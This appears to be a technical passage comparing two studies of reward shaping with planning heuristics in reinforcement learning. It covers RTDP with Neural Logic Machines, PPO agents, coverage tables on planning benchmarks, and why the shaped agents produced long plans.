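Shaping requires one new heuristic estimate per step, but an agent that uses the model to compare its options needs one for every applicable action. With 30 applicable actions, it needs 30 estimates per step. Storing the estimates saves work only when the agent meets the same state again.

Gehring and colleagues report that 50,000 training steps took 4 to 6 hours, or 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per step, including the network's updates. That may be acceptable when each step moves a real robot, but it is slow for simulated steps, because a planner could use the same time to search.

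For a single task with a complete, correct and deterministic model, planning is usually the better choice. A planner that reaches a bad branch or a dead end can return at once to any other state it has stored, whereas an agent has to act its way out or start again. In the three-block trap, a best-first search expands the stacked state once, reaches no new states from it and takes the other option, without needing ten loops to correct a value.

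Learning makes more sense when many tasks come from the same domain. If a learned heuristic saved 10 seconds of search per task, it would take 1,440 to 2,160 tasks to make up for 4 to 6 hours of training. Learning can also make sense when an agent has to react faster than a planner can search, or when outcomes are random and a fixed plan would soon fail. The reward is then a way to improve the planner's own heuristic. In nearly all of Gehring and colleagues' domains, shaped agents reached goals more often during training than unshaped ones, but the fair comparison for an agent with a model is a planner using the same heuristic.

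An agent with an incomplete model can combine planning with exploration. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) compared a Q-learner whose values start at 0 and which receives a penalty for each step with a version that remembers where each tried action led. The second version tries new actions in the same order but plans the shortest known way to the next one. In the worst case over all tasks with n states, both need a number of steps proportional to n³, as does any other method that doesn't know in advance what its actions do. In one family of tasks, the map reduces the growth to n². For a task in this family with 101 states, the plain learner can need at least 62,475 steps to reach the goal, while the planning version never needs more than 3,974.

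## Experiments on planning benchmarks

An agent with a model is best compared with a planner that uses the same heuristic, and Gehring and colleagues made this comparison in results published in June 2022. They tested whether heuristics, as "dense reward generators", could help an agent learn from small tasks in a domain and then help a planner solve larger ones. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a heuristic potential works better than other rewards when the learner stays the same, and they found much smaller differences.

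### Learning from small tasks

Gehring and colleagues used eight domains: Blocksworld with an arm, Ferry, Gripper, Logistics, Miconic, Satellite, Parking and Visitall. In Parking, cars have to change places along a row of kerbs, and in Visitall, an agent has to visit given cells of a grid. Each domain had 195 to 500 training tasks and 250 to 700 test tasks. The test tasks were much larger. In Blocksworld, for example, they had 10 to 50 blocks, compared with 2 to 6 in training.

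The learning algorithm is a modified version of RTDP, which improves its value estimates while it acts:

1. Pick a training task at random and start from its initial state.
2. Use the symbolic model to predict where each applicable action leads. The value of an action is its shaped reward plus γ times the network's output for the next state. Choose an action by these values.
3. Store the new state in a buffer, which holds the latest 6,000 states.
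4. Draw 25 stored states and move the network's output for each one slightly towards the average value of the actions there.
5. Return to step 1 at a goal, at a state with no applicable actions, or after 40 actions.

The buffer stores states separately by task size. Larger tasks take more steps, so their states would otherwise crowd out those from smaller tasks.

Ordinary RTDP updates a state towards the value of its best action. This version uses an average weighted by the softmax probabilities, so the network learns the value of a policy that sometimes makes mistakes. Even the perfect heuristic, h*, therefore needs a correction. Suppose γ = 1, and a state has one action that moves the agent a step closer to the goal and one that moves it a step further away. Under h*, their shaped rewards are 0 and −2. At the training temperature of 1, a new agent chooses them with probabilities of 88%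 and 12%, so the average shaped reward is −0.24 instead of 0.

The network is a Neural Logic Machine, an architecture Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019. It stores facts about single objects, such as "A is clear", in a list with one entry per object, and facts about pairs, such as "A is on B", in a square table. Goal facts have separate lists and tables. Each layer computes new lists and tables from the previous ones. It can copy a list into a table, or reduce a table to a list by taking the maximum over one of the two objects. The maximum tests whether some object has a property, so the network could work out that a block is clear because nothing is on it. All objects share the same weights, so a network trained on six blocks can also process fifty. The last layer outputs a single number, the residual R.

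For each domain, the researchers trained 20 networks with hadd, 20 with hFF and 20 without a heuristic, for 50,000 steps each. Each network then guided a greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimate, here h_γ − R. The search could evaluate up to 100,000 states per task with no time limit, so the test measures how well the estimates guide the search and ignores the extra time it takes to run the network.

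### Coverage before and after learning

The table gives the number of test tasks solved, averaged over the 20 networks where there was learning.

| Domain (tasks) | Learning, no heuristic | hadd alone | hadd with learning | hFF alone | hFF with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (250) | 73.1 | 126 | 186.6 | 87 | 104 |
| Ferry (250) | 40.4 | 138 | 233.9 | 250 | 250 |
| Gripper (250) | 47.5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
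| Logistics (250) | 0 | 106 | 54.1 | 243 | 79.8 |
| Miconic (442) | 143.3 | 442 | 442 | 442 | 440.8 |
| Parking (700) | 0.9 | 607 | 619 | 700 | 696.9 |
| Satellite (250) | 26.5 | 249 | 233.3 | 222 | 163.2 |
| Visitall (252) | 207.6 | 252 | 251.9 | 252 | 252 |

Agents that learned with a heuristic solved far more tasks than agents that learned without one. Gehring and colleagues infer that a more informative heuristic leads to a better learned one. But the heuristic is also part of the value estimate during testing, so it can increase the number of tasks solved even if it did not help training. In Parking, agents solved 0.9 tasks on average without shaping and 696.9 with hFF. Since hFF solved all 700 tasks without any learning, this gap is not evidence that shaping improved learning.

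Comparing each learned estimate with its own heuristic removes this problem. Learning clearly helped in three of the 16 comparisons (both heuristics in Blocksworld and hadd in Ferry) and clearly hurt in four (both heuristics in Logistics and in Satellite). With hFF in Parking, learning reduced the number of tasks solved by about three. The other eight comparisons showed no detectable change, mostly because the heuristic alone already solved every task. Over all 2,644 tasks, learning raised the number solved with hadd by about 101 and lowered the number solved with hFF by about 209. The best overall result, 2,446 tasks solved, came from hFF without learning.

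Gehring and colleagues also count Parking among the domains where learning improved coverage, but with hadd the gain of 12 tasks is well below the standard error of 32. They treat a difference as significant if it exceeds one standard error, which would happen by chance about a third of the time even if learning had no effect.

An earlier draft by Gehring and colleagues suggests that learning hurt performance where the heuristic was already accurate, because there was little to gain and training is noisy. This explanation fits hFF in Logistics, where delete relaxation loses little accuracy. It does not fit hadd, which solved only 106 of 250 Logistics tasks without learning and half as many after it.

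Network depth may partly explain why learning hurt performance with both heuristics in two domains, Logistics and Satellite. Gehring and colleagues report in their appendix that they used six layers in most domains but only four in these two, because deeper networks needed too much memory. A network with fewer layers can chain fewer inferences, so it may have learned corrections that worked on the small training tasks but failed on large ones. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not vary depth within a domain.

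Coverage cannot show improvements where the heuristic already solves every task, so Gehring and colleagues also compared how many states each search evaluated. With the best hFF network for each domain, search evaluated fewer states than with hFF alone in 200 of 250 Gripper tasks and all 442 Miconic tasks. Even in Logistics, it evaluated fewer in 167 tasks and more in 77. But Gehring and colleagues chose the best of 20 networks by its results on the test tasks. Someone using the method would have to choose a network on separate tasks and should expect a smaller gain. The average network would probably do worse still, because results varied a lot between networks. In Logistics, the best hFF network solved 189 tasks, while the networks averaged 79.8.

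The comparison with earlier learners has the same weakness as the comparison with unshaped agents. Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas had trained a graph neural network with PPO, without a planning heuristic, and Gehring and colleagues retrained it on their own tasks. They report that their agents beat it in seven of eight domains with either heuristic. Their table supports this for hFF but shows only six domains for hadd, because in Ferry the hadd agents solved 233.9 tasks and the earlier network solved 240. Without a heuristic, their agents beat the earlier network in three domains, lost in four and tied at 0 in Logistics. Most of the advantage therefore came from the planner's heuristic rather than the network or the training method.

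The published paper contains no experiment that separates the heuristic's effect on training from its effect on search. The residual only corrects the heuristic, so such a test would need a second network, trained to reproduce their sum and then used alone in the search. The experiments also hardly test the discounted form, since −h_γ is almost identical to −h at the discount factor used.

### Goals reached during training

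Gehring and colleagues also counted how often each agent reached a goal during its 50,000 training steps. This count measures the heuristic's effect on training more directly, because it doesn't depend on the final search.

| Domain | No heuristic | hadd | hFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 362 | 527 | 621 |
| Ferry | 516 | 976 | 949 |
| Gripper | 275 | 673 | 600 |
| Logistics | 93 | 502 | 488 |
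| Miconic | 542 | 708 | 722 |
| Parking | 400 | 809 | 814 |
| Satellite | 212 | 658 | 654 |
| Visitall | 211 | 198 | 350 |

With hFF the agents reached more goals in every domain, and five times as many in Logistics. With hadd they reached more goals in every domain except Visitall. Most of these differences are large compared with the variation between networks, so the heuristics almost certainly helped.

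It is less clear that the heuristic helped the agents learn. The agent adds the heuristic to its network's output whenever it chooses an action, so an agent that never updated its network would also reach more goals with hFF than without. The study has no such agent for comparison. In Logistics, the hFF agents reached goals far more often than the unshaped ones, but training reduced the number of test tasks their heuristic solved from 243 to 79.8.

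The counts also cast doubt on the claim that the heuristic gives the agent a policy that quickly reaches a goal in each training episode. If each training step is one action, as in the published algorithm, 50,000 steps make at least 1,250 episodes of up to 40 actions. With 621 goals reached in Blocksworld, fewer than half of the episodes then succeeded, even with the better heuristic. At most 28% succeeded in Visitall, and at most 78% in Ferry, the best case.

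In Visitall, hadd can mislead the agent. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with one unvisited cell on its left and five on its right. It should go left first, which takes 7 moves in total, while going right first takes 11. hadd adds up the distances to all unvisited cells, 1 + (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 16. A step left visits one cell but takes the agent further from the other five, so hadd rises to 20. A step right lowers it to 12. With the step penalty and γ = 1, the shaped rewards are −5 for left and +3 for right, and a new agent goes right more than 99.9% of the time. hFF is 6 before and after either step, so it favours neither direction. An agent that follows hadd therefore tends to leave single cells behind, and going back for them may take more than its limit of 40 actions. This would explain why hadd did no better than no heuristic, although Gehring and colleagues did not examine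 the cause.

The exact counts need some caution because they changed greatly between the 2021 draft by Gehring and colleagues and the published version. For Blocksworld, the draft reports 4,691 without a heuristic, 4,808 with hadd and 5,089 with hFF, about ten times the published counts. hFF raised the count by 8% in the draft and by 72% in the published version. Both versions list the same training settings, except that only the published one gives a buffer size. The published version mentions removing tasks whose initial state already satisfies the goal, which would otherwise count as successes, but it is unclear whether that could explain so large a drop. The three agents rank in nearly the same order in both versions in every domain, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

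### Nine rewards for one learner

Shuhailo and colleagues varied only the reward and kept the network, algorithm and settings fixed. They tested on nine domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They used PPO to train a small graph neural network that scores each state the agent could enter next, and a softmax turns the scores into action probabilities. The agent uses the planning model to list the next states, but the heuristic influences its choice of action only through the reward.

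The agent went through each domain's tasks in order ten times. On each task it acted until it reached a goal, ran out of applicable actions or had used 30 seconds, and then updated its networks. The results are the percentages of these tasks that it solved, averaged over three training runs. There were no separate test tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the agent generalises.

The rewards use o(s), the number of goal facts that are true in state s. Shuhailo and colleagues want a reward to rank runs by the highest o they reach and, when runs tie, to prefer the shorter one. The table lists the reward designs and their average results.

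| Design | Reward for a step from s to s' | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic potential | terminal reward + γφ(s') − φ(s), with φ = −h | 41.6% |
| Terminal reward | o of the last state at the end of the run, 0 before | 40.4% |
| Goal-count change | o(s') − o(s) | 39.5% |
| Terminal reward with step cost | terminal reward − c | 39.1% |
| Goal-count change with decay | o(s') − o(s) + δ/(t+2) − δ/(t+1) at step t | 38.9% |
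| Goal-count change with step cost | o(s') − o(s) − c | 38.6% |
| New best | rise in the highest o so far | 32.6% |
| Relative change | [o(s') − o(s)] / o(s) | 28.1% |
| Preference pairs | none; the policy learns to favour the better of two runs | 23.5% |

The terminal reward is less sparse than the goal-only reward usually used as the baseline for shaping. A run that ends with four of five packages in place can earn 4, while one that delivers none earns 0. The unshaped agent can therefore learn something from failed runs, which leaves less room for a heuristic to improve learning.

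With γ = 1, rewarding the change in goal count is a form of potential-based shaping added to the terminal reward. Let the potential be the goal count o(s), except in the last state, where it is 0. Every step before the last then earns o(s') − o(s), and the last step earns the same amount because its terminal reward is o(s') and shaping subtracts o(s). The experiment therefore compares no shaping, shaping with the goal count, and shaping with a planner's heuristic. The goal count scored slightly below no shaping, and the heuristic scored slightly above it.

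The formula for relative change probably explains its poor result. Going from one satisfied goal fact to two earns (2 − 1)/1 = 1, and going back to one earns (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. An agent can therefore earn 0.5 per round by repeatedly delivering a second package and picking it up again, without making progress, much like the agent on the bicycle. The design did worst relative to the terminal reward in Blocksworld, Satellite and Transport (trucks delivering packages), where actions can undo at least some of the goals. It lost nothing in Spanner, where a tightened nut stays tight. But preference pairs, which have no such loop, also did badly in the same three domains, so some of the pattern may reflect where learning matters most.

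### Where the heuristic potential led

This table shows the percentage of tasks solved in each domain with the heuristic potential, compared with the terminal reward, the goal-count change and the preference pairs.

| Domain | Terminal reward | Goal-count change | Heuristic potential | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.9 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 6.0 |
| Ferry | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
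| Floortile | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Miconic | 11.5 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| Rovers | 56.4 | 52.0 | 60.7 | 52.9 |
| Satellite | 70.4 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 36.3 |
| Sokoban | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Spanner | 77.1 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| Transport | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 11.8 |

The heuristic potential had the best result of all nine designs in Blocksworld, Rovers and Transport, and the worst in Miconic. On average it scored 1.2 points higher than the terminal reward, but without Blocksworld and Rovers it scored 0.1 points lower over the remaining seven domains. With three runs per design, its lead in Rovers is about four standard errors, but its lead in Blocksworld is less than two and could be due to chance, as could its deficits in Ferry and Miconic.

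Several domains could hardly show a difference between designs. No design solved more than 13% of the tasks in Ferry, Floortile, Miconic or Sokoban. Preference pairs scored best in Spanner, but that method appears to have learned very little elsewhere, so even a weak policy must solve most Spanner tasks. Blocksworld, Satellite and Transport separate good learners from bad ones most clearly. The heuristic potential gained 7.3 points in Blocksworld, lost 1.4 in Satellite and gained 1.3 in Transport.

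Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that, for PPO in their setting, common shaping strategies do not consistently outperform sparse rewards. Their claim that the choice of reward has a limited effect applies only to the top six designs, which scored within three points of each other. Bad rewards lowered the agent's performance much more than good ones raised it.

The main text describes h only as a cost-to-go heuristic, without specifying which one. This makes the result harder to interpret, because hmax, hadd and hFF give very different guidance. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an optimistic potential does better than one that can overestimate.

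### Why the plans were long

Shuhailo and colleagues found that the heuristic potential often produced much longer plans than other designs, as they show for Rovers. They advise against using it where plan length matters. The terminal reward to which the potential is added largely explains the problem.

Shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of plans, and without discounting, the terminal reward does not rank shorter plans higher. In the corridor with three buttons, for example, a successful run of 9 steps and another of 13 both satisfy three goal facts, so with γ = 1 each has a terminal reward of 3. Shaping with hFF adds the estimate at the start, which is 7, bringing both totals to 10. With the step-penalty reward that Gehring and colleagues use, the same runs would return −9 + 7 = −2 and −13 + 7 = −6.

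Shuhailo and colleagues also trained with γ = 0.99, which creates a weak preference for reaching the goal sooner. Discounted to the start, the terminal rewards of the two runs are then 2.77 and 2.66. The preference almost disappears in long tasks, because a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value, so an agent that far from the goal gains almost nothing by getting there faster.

At γ = 0.99, the potential −h also rewards the agent for doing nothing, and here no step penalty offsets that bonus. When h = 100, each idle step gives a reward of 1, as much as one satisfied goal fact at the end. PPO learned from windows of 100 steps and gave less weight to later rewards within each window, so whether the bonus cancelled out depended on how accurate its value estimates were.

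The missing step penalty does not explain everything, because the goal-count change has no step penalty either, yet it gave the shortest plans on many tasks. At γ = 0.99, the goal-count change rewards the agent for satisfying each goal fact early, while the terminal reward comes only at the end, which may account for part of the difference. The heuristic potential also solved more Rovers tasks, which would raise any average over solved tasks if the additional tasks are large.

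A step penalty would be the natural remedy, but the study did not combine one with the heuristic potential. Adding a constant penalty per step lowered coverage by 1.3 points with the terminal reward and by 0.9 points with the goal-count change. The decay term in another design is meant to favour short plans without lowering coverage. Its contributions also cancel along a run, leaving δ/(n + 1) − δ after n steps. Since δ must be less than 1, the 9-step run in the corridor receives less than 0.03 more than the 13-step run, which a learner could easily miss.

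### Why the two studies differ

The heuristic's effect looks enormous in Gehring and colleagues' study and tiny in Shuhailo and colleagues', mainly because the first study relies on the heuristic more. Gehring and colleagues' agent uses it to choose every action from the first step of training, and their planner uses it again in the final search. Shuhailo and colleagues' agent starts with no preference for states closer to the goal. It has to enter such states, collect the shaped reward and then adjust its policy, and once trained it chooses actions without the heuristic.

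The final tests also differ. Greedy best-first search could use 100,000 evaluations to recover from misleading estimates, while the PPO agent followed a single path. This difference favours Gehring and colleagues' method regardless of how well either agent learned.

Hoffmann places Ferry and most versions of Miconic in his easiest group of domains under h+, where a state with a lower estimate is never far away. hFF alone solved every test task that Gehring and colleagues generated in these two domains. The PPO agent with the heuristic potential solved only 5.5% of the competition tasks in Ferry and 10.4% in Miconic, and no other reward did much better. The two experiments used different tasks and limits, so their results are not directly comparable. But if the potential resembled hFF, its shape is unlikely to have been the obstacle. The agent may not have learned a good policy from the shaped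 rewards within ten passes, or its network, which passes information between objects only once, may have been unable to represent one.

The 2025 temporal-planning study by Brugnara and colleagues is closer to Gehring and colleagues' approach because it also keeps the heuristic in the learned estimate, which usually helped when there was a step penalty. *Shaping Reward Signals in Reinforcement Learning Using Constraint Programming*, by Gilles Pesant and colleagues, also tests potential-based shaping on a planning task, but derives the potential from a constraint programming model, which describes a problem by variables and the conditions their values must satisfy. The potential uses estimated probabilities for those values, and the experiments examine how the choice of model affects the shaping. A planner's heuristic also depends on the model, since two symbolic descriptions of the same task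 can give different estimates.

To test how much using the heuristic to choose actions matters, one could subtract h(s') from the PPO network's score for each next state. This would give an untrained agent nearly the same preferences as Gehring and colleagues' agent. One could then train it with and without the shaped reward, on the same tasks and with a named heuristic.
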